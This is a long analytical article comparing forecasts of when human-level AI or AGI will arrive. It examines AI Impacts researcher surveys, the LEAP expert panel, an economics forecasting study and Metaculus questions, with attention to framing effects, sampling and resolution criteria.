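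The researchers who were asked how likely HLMI was within a fixed number of years were just as divided. Their median estimate for 20 years was 30 percent, but 15 percent of respondents gave a probability of 4 percent or lower, and another 15 percent gave 75 percent or higher. The median for 40 years was 50 percent.

Those answers also depended on the form of the question, which is a problem with the method. Researchers who named years put the even chance 20 years away, while those who named probabilities put it 40 years away. Grace and colleagues found the same two-to-one ratio in their fitted curves, which gave 17 years (2040) for the first form and 34 years (2057) for the second. The published date of 2047 comes from pooling the two halves of the sample. Using only one form would have made that date seven years earlier or ten years later, even with the same population surveyed in the same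 month.

This is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by the wording of a question. It appeared in the same direction in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, and it affects easier questions too. Half the sample estimated how likely it was that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, and their median answer was 50 percent. The other half estimated the year when that likelihood would reach 50 percent, and only about 15 percent of them chose 2043 or later.

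It is unclear why asking about fixed years produces later dates. The list of 10, 20 and 40 years may lead people to think that 40 years is a normal wait, or they may dislike giving high percentages to dates that feel close. Nobody knows which form of the question gets closer to what researchers believe after careful thought, so pooling the two is reasonable, but there is no special reason to think the pooled date is right.

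### Every task in 2042, every occupation in 2098

The largest framing effect, if it is one, is the gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which concerns tasks, and full automation of labor (FAOL), which concerns occupations. An occupation consists of tasks. A nurse, for example, takes blood pressure, lifts patients, reassures relatives and decides whom to see next. If machines could do all of these better and more cheaply, it is hard to see what would remain of the job to automate. HLMI should therefore arrive at the same time as FAOL or after it. Respondents instead put FAOL later, by 75 years in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024.

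Differences between respondents are unlikely to explain the gap, because the software assigned the questions at random. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes it, and according to Portfolio the team still found it unclear in the 2024 round. They offer several possible explanations.

One is that the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", while the FAOL question doesn't. Respondents who worry about a great war, for instance, would then have a reason to give FAOL a later date. Adamczewski's figures for 2023 allow a rough test. In 2051 the FAOL curve stands at 20 percent and the HLMI curve at slightly over 50 percent. If the assumption were the only difference, the chance of FAOL by 2051 would be at least the chance of no disruption multiplied by the chance of HLMI:

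0.2 ≥ *P*(no disruption) × 0.5

The researchers would then have to believe that a disruption serious enough to hold back automation is at least 60 percent likely by 2051. Some may believe this, but it seems far too pessimistic for the group as a whole, so the assumption can explain only part of the gap.

The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before the FAOL question, respondents forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and forecast when that would happen. Someone who has just forecast that machines won't replace, say, chief executives until 2100 can't consistently forecast full automation by 2050. The HLMI question doesn't require respondents to identify the hardest task, and many may have pictured ordinary office and laboratory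 work when they read "every task".

Respondents may also not think of the two events as closely connected. "Task" may suggest something short with a clear result, like the items on a benchmark, while "occupation" suggests responsibility for other people and years of accumulated judgement. This difference shouldn't matter under the survey's definitions, since exercising judgement is also a task, but people answering dozens of questions in 15 minutes don't apply definitions that strictly. AI Impacts could easily test both explanations by giving a random part of the sample the HLMI question after the same run of occupations. If the date moved decades later, question order would be the main cause.

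The 2023 survey also asked researchers how far their own area of AI had progressed towards human-level ability since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same average speed, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, compared with 24 years from the direct question about HLMI and 93 from the one about FAOL. The extrapolation covers only areas in which AI researchers work, so it provides little evidence about jobs such as plumbing, but it suggests that the HLMI answers are closer than the FAOL answers to how respondents see their own field.

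The gap limits what anyone can conclude from a single date. A writer can accurately cite the survey's HLMI date, 2042, to argue that experts agree with company leaders, or its FAOL date, 2098, to argue that the leaders' forecasts are marketing. Adamczewski found that the press has reported the HLMI results far more widely, so readers have mostly seen the date closest to the leaders' forecasts.

His own remedy is to pool the two questions. He also replaces the average of the individual probabilities with their median. This is how the 2023 answers look under each treatment:

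| Treatment of the 2023 answers | 20 percent | 50 percent | 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His recalculated FAOL date is 2110, where the published paper has 2116.)

Averaging gives 2843 because a sizeable minority thinks the event will take many centuries or never happen. The median removes that distortion but creates another, because it gives early forecasters no extra weight for being very confident. This helps to explain why the pooled 20 percent year is 2048, while the HLMI answers alone give 2031. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement and "moderate" confidence in pooling the questions.

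Pooling makes sense if the two questions describe the same event, and AI Impacts already pools answers to its fixed-year and fixed-probability questions. But if the series of occupation questions makes the FAOL answers artificially late, pooling would only halve that error. A middle date would also represent hardly any respondents, because the FAOL answers for 2080 and 2100 form large clusters near zero and 100 percent.

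Adamczewski's advice on presenting the results is easier to accept than his choice of median. He would never publish only the year in which the probability of full automation reaches 50 percent. He suggests saying that experts think full automation is unlikely (20 percent) by 2048 but probable (80 percent) by 2103. He would also show how much the experts disagree. For 2048, the middle half of them gave probabilities from 1 to 60 percent.

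The change between rounds is more reliable than any of these dates, because a constant bias in the wording would distort every round in the same way. From 2022 to 2023, the dates for both HLMI and FAOL became earlier. Even the researchers who answered the fixed-years version of the question, which produces later dates, gave an earlier date for HLMI than the whole 2022 sample had. Both dates moved again in 2024. Between 2022 and 2024, AI researchers came to expect human-level machines sooner, and this claim is much safer than the claim that they expect them in 2042.

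### Who answered the survey

Critics of the survey often begin with its response rate, which was 15 percent. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on its methods that this is normal for a project of its size. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26 percent, but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10 percent. A similar 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4 percent.

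That reply shows that the survey is no worse than others, not that the people who answered resemble those who didn't. AI Impacts also has some evidence on this, from looking up the backgrounds of many non-respondents in 2023. Women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate, but they made up only about a tenth of the population, so the effect on the results is small. People with an undergraduate degree from Asia took part at 84 percent of the overall rate, and they expect HLMI sooner than others do, so correcting for this would make the survey's date a little earlier.

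Selection by opinion is harder to detect. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field, which would make the dates too early. AI Impacts' main defence is that most people don't know what they are agreeing to until they open the survey, and that 95 percent of those who answer any question reach the end. It also found that only 7.6 percent of respondents had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI, so enthusiasts can't have dominated the sample. That figure is less reassuring about the quality of the forecasts, because more than nine in ten of the people behind the 2047 date had not thought extensively about the question.

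The 2024 round is weaker in this respect. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a rate of 10 percent. The team then removed nearly a quarter of the respondents because it had invited them by mistake, which left 1,580. Removing them was right, but having to remove so many shows how error-prone it is to match thousands of authors' names to email addresses.

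The survey also probably includes too few people from the companies that build the most advanced models. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey accept this, and explain that these companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. If company staff expect AGI much sooner than academics do, the survey's date is later than the profession as a whole expects.

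That omission probably affects the results less than it might seem to. The 2023 curve rises from 20 percent in 2031 to 50 percent in 2047, or by nearly two percentage points a year. If the sample had contained nobody from the leading companies, when they should have made up a tenth of it, and every one of them was 95 percent sure of HLMI by 2047, including them would raise the average for 2047 from 50 to 54.5 percent. The average would then reach 50 percent two or three years earlier. For it to reach 50 percent by 2031, company staff who were 95 percent sure of HLMI by *that* year would have to make up 40 percent of the sample. Including company staff in proportion to their numbers therefore can't reconcile the survey with the company leaders' forecasts. That would require an argument that insiders know something the other researchers don't, and that their opinions should be given extra weight.

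### Old answers from people who don't forecast for a living

The age of the answers matters more. Researchers completed the latest round in December 2024, long before they could have seen the agents that Hassabis cited as his reason for expecting AGI sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned its expert panel as recently as spring 2026.

The earlier surveys suggest only a rough range for the HLMI date researchers would give now. The date moved five years earlier, to about 2042, in the 14 months before December 2024. At the same pace, it would have moved almost eight years earlier again in the 22 months to October 2026, to about 2034. If researchers' opinions instead settled down, as they did between 2016 and 2022, the date would still be about 2042. Two intervals of rapid change are weak evidence of a trend, and the second change was less than half as large as the first. Still,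 2042 is probably several years too late as an estimate of what researchers think in late 2026.

Old answers could therefore explain a good part of the gap between the survey and the company leaders' forecasts, but probably not all of it. Even 2034 is five years after the latest year in Hassabis's October forecast.

The most damaging objection is that building AI systems and forecasting AI are different skills. Grace and colleagues raise it themselves, and note that subject experts have often forecast poorly. Some of the survey answers support this objection. In 2023, 206 of the 2,752 people who answered questions about milestones gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, for example a 50 percent chance by 2033 and 30 percent by 2043. This is impossible, since anything that has happened by 2033 has also happened by 2043. The analysts excluded those answers, but people who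 gave consistent probabilities could also have been guessing.

AI Impacts concedes that the experts' predictions are "inconsistent and unreliable", but argues that they are still useful because governments and companies have to act on some view of the future, and the guesses of many well-informed people are better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. It recommends treating the figures as rough estimates and responding with more careful analysis, not with policies that depend on the exact numbers.

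The published paper adds that averages of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate even when most of the guesses are bad. This is true when the errors are independent, so that guesses that are too early offset guesses that are too late. Averaging doesn't remove the framing effects. When a question with fixed years makes half the sample give later dates, the errors are all in the same direction, and inviting another 20,000 researchers would only measure the distorted answer more precisely. The survey is good evidence of what AI researchers say and how that has changed, but much weaker evidence of when HLMI will arrive.

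### The Cybernews poll

A far more recent poll, which Cybernews conducted online with 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, gives a much earlier date. The answers that Playtech reports add up to 46.6 percent of respondents expecting AGI by October 2028 and 66 percent by October 2031. Both totals include the 22.3 percent who thought AGI already existed. The median respondent therefore expected AGI in roughly three years, about when Hassabis expects it.

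That is about 13 years earlier than the HLMI date from AI Impacts, but the two polls differ in definition, timing and method. Cybernews's definition of AGI covers only a wide range of intellectual tasks. A system could meet it even if it couldn't lay bricks, failed at many kinds of office work and cost more than a human worker. The Cybernews respondents also answered 22 months later. They gave periods of time, so the median is the middle respondent's expected date, whereas AI Impacts averages probabilities across all respondents. It is quite possible that the looser definition and the passage of time account for the whole difference, in which case the poll would be consistent with the 2024 survey.

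The poll is also much less reliable. It had about one-fifteenth as many respondents as the 2024 survey. They qualified by having written or contributed to papers on AI, including preprints, which need no review, whereas AI Impacts requires a recent publication at a selective venue. Even if Cybernews had drawn its 103 people at random, chance could easily move the 46.6 percent by ten points in either direction, which would put the median anywhere from late 2028, or slightly earlier, to 2031. There is also no reason to think that researchers who answer a news site's questions about the dangers of AI are a random sample of the field.

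Cybernews also asked about superintelligence, meaning a system considerably better than the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. About six respondents, or 5.9 percent, said that it already exists. Some of them may have very generous standards, and others may have answered carelessly. The 22.3 percent who say that AGI exists probably include a few such respondents, which is a reason to treat the survey's other results with caution.

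The poll is more useful for showing what researchers think AGI still requires, which AI Impacts' headline dates don't cover. Of the respondents, 52.4 percent said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4 percent thought current methods were sufficient, and 26.2 percent thought they might be. Since 66 percent also said that AGI exists or will arrive within five years, that group must include at least 19 people who said it needs a breakthrough. Unless they contradicted themselves, these respondents expect both the breakthrough and AGI by 2031. Hassabis took a similar position in January, when he bet that AGI would need one or two breakthroughs, though he allowed up to ten years for them.

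## Panels of experts and superforecasters

AI Impacts draws a fresh sample of researchers for each survey, and most of them have not thought much about when human-level AI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute questions the same people month after month in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In spring 2026, the panel's experts gave 2050 as their median year for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. Without that assumption, the year by which they see a 50 percent chance of AGI is in the late 2050s.

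### How LEAP works

The panel began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts as people policymakers would be likely to consult. According to *Introducing LEAP*, 119 of them (over a third) work on AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry and 68 are economists. LEAP's experts are therefore a much broader group than the published AI researchers in AI Impacts' surveys. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

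Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2 percent for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The rest did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Those contests were mostly about geopolitics, and skill in that area may not carry over to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that predictions made in 2022 by superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

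The institute sends out a new set of questions, called a wave, every month and plans to continue through 2028. In the first three waves, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explained their forecasts in writing. For many questions they gave a range as well as a central estimate, so Murphy and colleagues could separate each expert's own uncertainty from disagreement among the experts. Each accounted for about half of the total variation.

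Surveying the same people again also makes it easier to tell whether opinion has changed, because a change in the sample can't explain the difference. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But about a third of the 399 experts and superforecasters on the 2025 panel are missing from the comparison, and they may have changed their minds differently.

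LEAP also provides some evidence on whether AI Impacts would get an earlier date if it surveyed more company staff. The institute compared its four kinds of expert in pairs on every question where one answer clearly implies more AI progress than another. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. People in the AI industry did not systematically expect faster progress than economists. However, only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the comparison could miss it if staff at those companies held quite different views.

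### The AGI question

Wave 8 ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. For this wave, the institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The standard is based on human performance in 2025, so it doesn't rise if professionals improve by using AI.

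For tax advisers, this means a system that is better than nine in ten of them at nine-tenths of their desk work. If the same system couldn't match good insurance underwriters, it would not count as AGI. (A footnote in the institute's report gives a different threshold, "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That demands more skill but doesn't require success in every occupation. The longer definition is probably the one panelists used, since it is specific enough to judge.)

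Panelists forecast whether and when more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, and their median year was 2047.

The heading above these results in the institute's report mentions "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" and leaves out the condition. Many readers will therefore take 2050 to be the year by which the experts think AGI is as likely as not. To find that year, the conditional forecast has to be turned into an ordinary one:

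P(AGI by year *t*) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by year *t*, if it arrives before 2100)

| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Chance without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25 percent | 20 percent |
| 2050 | 50 percent | 40 percent |
| 2065 | 75 percent | 60 percent |
| End of 2099 | 100 percent | 80 percent |

For the last column to reach 50 percent, the conditional chance must reach 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5 percent. That is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065, so if the chance rises evenly between those years, their 50 percent year is 2057 or 2058. If the median expert had given AGI a 90 percent chance of arriving before 2100 instead of 80 percent, the same calculation would give 2053, and a 70 percent chance would give 2063. The superforecasters' chance by 2047 is 40 percent, so their 50 percent year must also be later than the published date.

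Multiplying medians is only a rough guide, because the person with the median answer to one question may have an unusual answer to the other. Here are three invented experts:

| Expert | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 percent | 50 percent | 47.5 percent |
| B | 80 percent | 20 percent | 16 percent |
| C | 30 percent | 90 percent | 27 percent |
| Median | 80 percent | 50 percent | 27 percent |

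Multiplying the medians in the first two columns gives 40 percent, but the median of the experts' actual forecasts is 27 percent. Much of the gap comes from Expert C, who doubts that AGI will come this century but thinks that, if it does, something close to current methods will produce it soon, which is a coherent view. If the experts who were surest of AGI also expected it earliest, the same person would be in the middle of every column and the multiplication would be exact. The institute could avoid this possible error by multiplying each expert's two answers before taking the median.

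AI Impacts' date of 2042 for HLMI doesn't assume that HLMI arrives this century, so it should be compared with the late 2050s, not with 2050. LEAP's date is surprisingly late, given that its event leaves out physical work and lets the machine cost five times as much as a person. LEAP's experts also answered some 16 months after AI Impacts' researchers, so they can't be expecting a longer wait because their answers are older.

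In other ways LEAP's event is harder to achieve. HLMI has to beat human workers, while LEAP's AGI has to beat very good ones, be on sale and convince most of a panel. The wording may also matter. AI Impacts' respondents expected the automation of every *occupation* to come decades after the automation of every *task*, and under LEAP's definition panelists have to think about every non-physical occupation. If that prompts them to picture the hardest jobs, LEAP's date could be late for the same reason as AI Impacts' date for full automation.

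The institute has published results from two more waves. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers Wave 9, from May and June, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers Wave 10, which closed on 7 July. Both are about the consequences of slow or rapid AI progress. Neither gives a new date for AGI, so the 2050 forecast dates from about four months before OpenAI released Astra.

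### Forecasting what a panel will say

The institute asks what a panel will agree on so that it can score the forecasts. People may disagree about whether a system is AGI, but a vote gives a definite result. The disadvantage is that each answer combines a belief about AI with a belief about how the panel will vote.

The LEAP question about "rapid" progress shows how confusing this can be. The experts' average answer was 23 percent. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous writer titotal works through how someone who believes there is a 23 percent chance of rapid progress should answer three similar questions.

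1. *How likely is rapid progress?* The answer is 23 percent.
2. *How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?* Suppose the panel would choose "rapid" with 90 percent probability if progress really is rapid, and with 20 percent probability if it isn't. The answer is 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36 percent.
3. *What share of panelists will choose "rapid"?* Suppose that 49 of 57 panelists would do so if progress is rapid, and 11 if it isn't. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is about 20 panelists, or 35 percent. (The article gives 13 for the smaller group at one point, but its results follow only from 11.)

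Even the answer to the third question depends on how the institute scores it. The institute used a squared-error rule, under which the best answer is the weighted average. If the penalty grew in proportion to the error instead, the best answer would be the more likely outcome, 11 panelists, or about 20 percent. A careful forecaster could therefore give four different numbers based on the same belief about AI.

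The institute had asked the third question, but a footnote in its report described the second, and the main text presented the result as an answer to the first. titotal argues that if the institute could confuse the three questions, many respondents probably did too. The question ran to three and a half pages, nearly all of it describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster on the panel, David Mathers, has said he misread it. The institute could correct its report, but it could not correct the answers because nobody knows which question each respondent had in mind.

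Ezra Karger, one of the institute's researchers, defended the approach by arguing that even a forecaster who will call progress rapid whatever happens can provide useful information by predicting what his peers will say, and that the institute can reward him if he is right. Karger also argued that the error had no large effect on the report's main findings, and titotal accepts that this is a fair point.

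But a question about the panel can't by itself show what a respondent thinks about AI. Someone may put the chance that the panel chooses "rapid" at 50 percent because they think rapid progress is an even bet and the panel will judge it correctly, or because they think the panelists will answer at random. titotal suggests asking people directly how likely rapid progress is, then adding questions about the panel that the institute can score. This would make the survey slightly longer, but it is clearly better than guessing what people meant.

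The Wave 8 question about AGI avoids the worst of the confusion because experts give a real probability that a majority will agree, but this still isn't the probability that AGI will exist. Doubts about the panel push a low probability up, as in titotal's example, and a high one down. An expert who is 88 percent sure that AGI will exist before 2100, and who expects the panel to judge correctly nine times in ten either way, should answer 0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.1, or 80 percent. Some of the 20-point gap between LEAP's median and 100 percent could therefore be doubt about the panel.

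Relying on a panel's judgment may also affect the dates. Nobody is likely to test a system in every office job, so panelists would have to judge from partial evidence, and a cautious majority might take years to agree. The institute plans to run LEAP only through 2028, so someone would have to assemble a new panel to judge a forecast for 2050, and its members might have different standards.

### Economists who expect capable AI and ordinary growth

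Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked separately what AI will be able to do and what that will do to the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. (This appears to be the survey that Chivers reported on.)

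The survey took eight hours on average, and Karger and colleagues paid the experts $100 an hour. Respondents had far more time to think than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, but there were far fewer of them. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 (3 percent) finished, and some of those turned out not to meet the study's criteria. The economists who took part were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited. Weighting the economists' answers by experience and region made little difference to the main results.

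Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that would take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and can do years of research in months or days. The researchers told respondents to consider only what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as a person, not how widely people would use it.

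The chances for AI progress below are averages, and the economic forecasts are medians. The 62 percent figure for AI specialists comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), which has the same title as the paper. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6 percent in early 2025.

| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | Yearly US growth, 2045–2049 | The same, if progress is rapid | Labour force participation in 2050, if progress is rapid |
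|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61 percent | 2.5 percent | 3.5 percent | 55 percent |
| AI specialists | 62 percent | 3.0 percent | 5.3 percent | 54 percent |
| Superforecasters | 55 percent | 2.5 percent | 4.0 percent | 54.6 percent |
| Public | 59 percent | 2.8 percent | 4.5 percent | 57.7 percent |

The economists expected almost exactly as much progress as the AI specialists did, although economists have a reputation for being sceptical about AI. All the groups considered the rapid scenario the least likely. The economists gave it 14 percent on average, the superforecasters 12.6 percent and the public 18.1 percent.

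The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance by 2030, which is hard to reconcile with LEAP's experts giving AGI only about a 20 percent chance by 2039. The rapid scenario is about as demanding as LEAP's AGI and also includes capable robots. The two forecasts came from different people, but LEAP found no systematic differences between economists and other experts.

The form of the question probably explains much of the mismatch. The rapid scenario counts if it is the closest of three descriptions, even though the world could fall well short of it. Optimists also raise an average more than a median, and people shown three options tend to give each some probability. This study, too, asked which scenario a panel of experts would choose, so respondents' doubts about the panel may have raised the figure, as in titotal's example.

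The list of scenarios may also have made fast progress seem normal. Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error in the LEAP report, argues in a comment on titotal's article that even LEAP's slow scenario assumes a great deal, including robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents who expected less still had to choose "slow", and others may have taken that scenario as the least that could happen. The 61 percent is therefore better evidence that economists and AI specialists agree than that either group has the probability right.

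The economists expected this progress to have little effect on growth. They forecast growth of 2.5 percent a year, which is barely above the 2.4 percent of the previous five years but higher than most official forecasts. Their most common reason was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, and they cited electrification, cars and personal computers as examples. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres.

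They expected larger changes in the rapid scenario, with AI causing about half of the fall in labour force participation. Karger and colleagues equate that half to roughly 10 million jobs. The AI specialists expected considerably faster growth in this scenario than the economists did. In Wave 10, LEAP's experts made a forecast similar to the specialists', expecting growth of 5 percent in advanced economies in 2050 if AI progress is rapid.

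Karger and colleagues also found that most of the disagreement in the experts' long-run forecasts was about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less was about how soon it would arrive. The economists' medians show roughly why. Growth of 3.5 percent in the rapid scenario and 2.5 percent overall implies about 2.3 percent in the other two scenarios combined. An economist who raised the chance of rapid progress from 14 to 34 percent would then raise the overall growth forecast by only about 0.2 percentage points.

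A low growth forecast is therefore poor evidence that an economist expects AGI to be far away. The typical economist in this study would forecast growth of only 3.5 percent in the late 2040s even if convinced that AI will surpass people at most tasks by 2030.

Whether that forecast is reasonable depends on how far AI can replace human labour. Karger and colleagues cite a review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek of economic models in which AI automates both production and research. In some of these models growth keeps accelerating, because a larger economy funds more machines and research, which enlarge it further. They also cite Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who estimate about a 50% chance of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly substitute for human workers.

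Electrification is a weaker precedent in such a world. The delay came partly from the need to redesign factories, and AI that surpasses engineers and managers could do much of that work. Building power stations, getting permits and finding customers would still take time. The economists were unsure of the net effect. In the rapid scenario, their median forecasts gave a 10 percent chance that growth in the late 2040s would be below 1 percent a year, and a 10 percent chance that it would be above 7 percent.

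## Forecasting platforms and prediction markets

LEAP's experts give new forecasts when the Forecasting Research Institute surveys them. On Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, anyone with an account can make or revise a forecast at any time. On 26 October 2026, the 50 percent dates for the site's two main AGI questions were 3 September 2027 and 8 November 2030, decades earlier than LEAP's. Prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi let people bet money on similar questions. The numbers on all of these sites depend heavily on the questions' resolution criteria.

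### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Each Metaculus forecaster spreads probability over a range of dates, which runs to about 2200 for these two questions. Metaculus averages the forecasters' latest distributions, giving more weight to recent ones. Unlike LEAP's 2050, the resulting 50 percent date is not conditional on AGI arriving this century.

Forecasters earn points, not money, for accuracy. About 1,800 or 1,900 people have forecast on each question since 2020, but recently updated forecasts carry more weight.

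### Two lists of tests

Anthony (2020) posed the easier question on Metaculus, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. Its original title was *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, which Metaculus had changed to "weakly general AI" by 2023. The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened seven months after the easier one. It requires a single system to pass four tests, according to a March 2026 copy of its rules in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*.

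| Question | Test | Present systems |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner silver prize | The contest no longer runs |
| Weak | 90 percent on a robust set of Winograd schemas | Met |
| Weak | 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Score met, training limit doubtful |
| Weak | All 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, after less than 100 hours of play | Apparently not shown within the limit |
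| Stronger | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | Apparently not shown |
| Stronger | Assembly of a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from written instructions | Apparently not shown |
| Stronger | 90 percent average on a broad set of exam questions by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues | Met |
| Stronger | 90 percent of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt | Probably within reach |

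Language models scored above 90 percent years ago on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader needs common sense to interpret. The SAT is also easy for a model such as Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. The limit on training data is a bigger obstacle because developers train their models on much of the public internet, which contains plenty of SAT papers, and have no commercial reason to leave them out.

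In the Loebner contest, judges chatted by text with people and programs and tried to tell them apart. No program ever won the silver prize, and the contest last took place in 2019. In March 2025, Metaculus closed a separate question about the prize, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), as "Ambiguous". The weak question requires only a test of the same type, so someone could organise a new one. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that this is the hardest of the four items because it is the only adversarial one. Judges can keep probing wherever a program seems weak, instead of asking a fixed set of questions as in an exam.

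The physical task probably explains much of the gap between the two questions. In October 2025, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had a median of May 2029, four years before the stronger question's median at the time. A year later, Metaculus forecasters expected superintelligence about 28 months after weak AGI. Adding the two medians gives a date around January 2030, ten months before the median for the first "general" system. These forecasts come from different groups of people, and medians don't strictly add up, but the order makes sense if many forecasters expect a superintelligent system that still can't assemble the model car.

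Either a public demonstration or a confident, credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria can settle the weak question. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The stronger question can be settled in the same ways, according to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of it on the play-money betting site Manifold. Brockman's "we're there" couldn't settle either question, because he was not claiming that Astra had passed these tests.

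### Why the weak question's date moved later

| Date of forecast | Weak question, median | Stronger question, median |
|---|---|---|
| About February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| November 2025 | November 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
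| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

From August 2025 to July 2026, the median date for the weak question moved 16 months further into the future, even though AI models improved greatly. A median moves later whenever time passes and the event doesn't happen, even if nobody changes their mind, so the shift doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters became more pessimistic.

On 31 August 2025, Metaculus showed a 25 percent chance of weak AGI by 9 January 2026, 50 percent by 19 April 2027 and 75 percent by 5 June 2030. Suppose a forecaster held exactly these views, and 9 January came without a qualifying system. The forecaster must now drop the 25 percent that lay before that date. The new median is the date that divides the remaining 75 percent in half, which is where the old curve reached

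25 + 75 ÷ 2 = 62.5 percent.

That is halfway between the old 50 and 75 percent points. If the probability is spread evenly between those dates, the new median is November 2028, which is 19 months later than the old one even though no opinion about AI has changed.

The same calculation for late July 2026 gives a date in 2029, but the actual median was August 2028. Forecasters had become somewhat more optimistic than their old curve implied, even though the published date moved later. The calculation is rough because the group of active forecasters changes and the real curve isn't straight between the quartiles, but it still shows that the later date is poor evidence of pessimism.

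The passage of time without AGI explains less of the 2025 shift in the stronger question's median, which moved from April 2030 to June 2033 in about eight months. In early 2025, the forecast was a 25 percent chance of AGI by October 2026. If that probability was evenly spread, about a tenth of the total fell within those eight months. Removing that tenth would move the median to late 2031, only about half of the change. The rest probably reflects a real loss of optimism during 2025 or new doubts about how the question would resolve.

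Doubts about how a question will be resolved affect some forecasters. *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, another Manifold market, opened when the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025. One trader bet against it because the criteria included the game Montezuma's Revenge and required a unified system. Another objected to letting "industry experts" decide, arguing that they are biased. Neither objection is mainly about when AI will become generally capable.

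But such doubts can't fully explain the dates either, because between July and October 2026 the weak question's median moved almost a year earlier and the stronger one's about two years. During that period OpenAI released Astra, which scored 62.7 percent under standard conditions on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). A system that can work out the rules of a new environment is more likely to manage an old Atari game. If the date had been late only because the Loebner contest is defunct, a better model would have made little difference.

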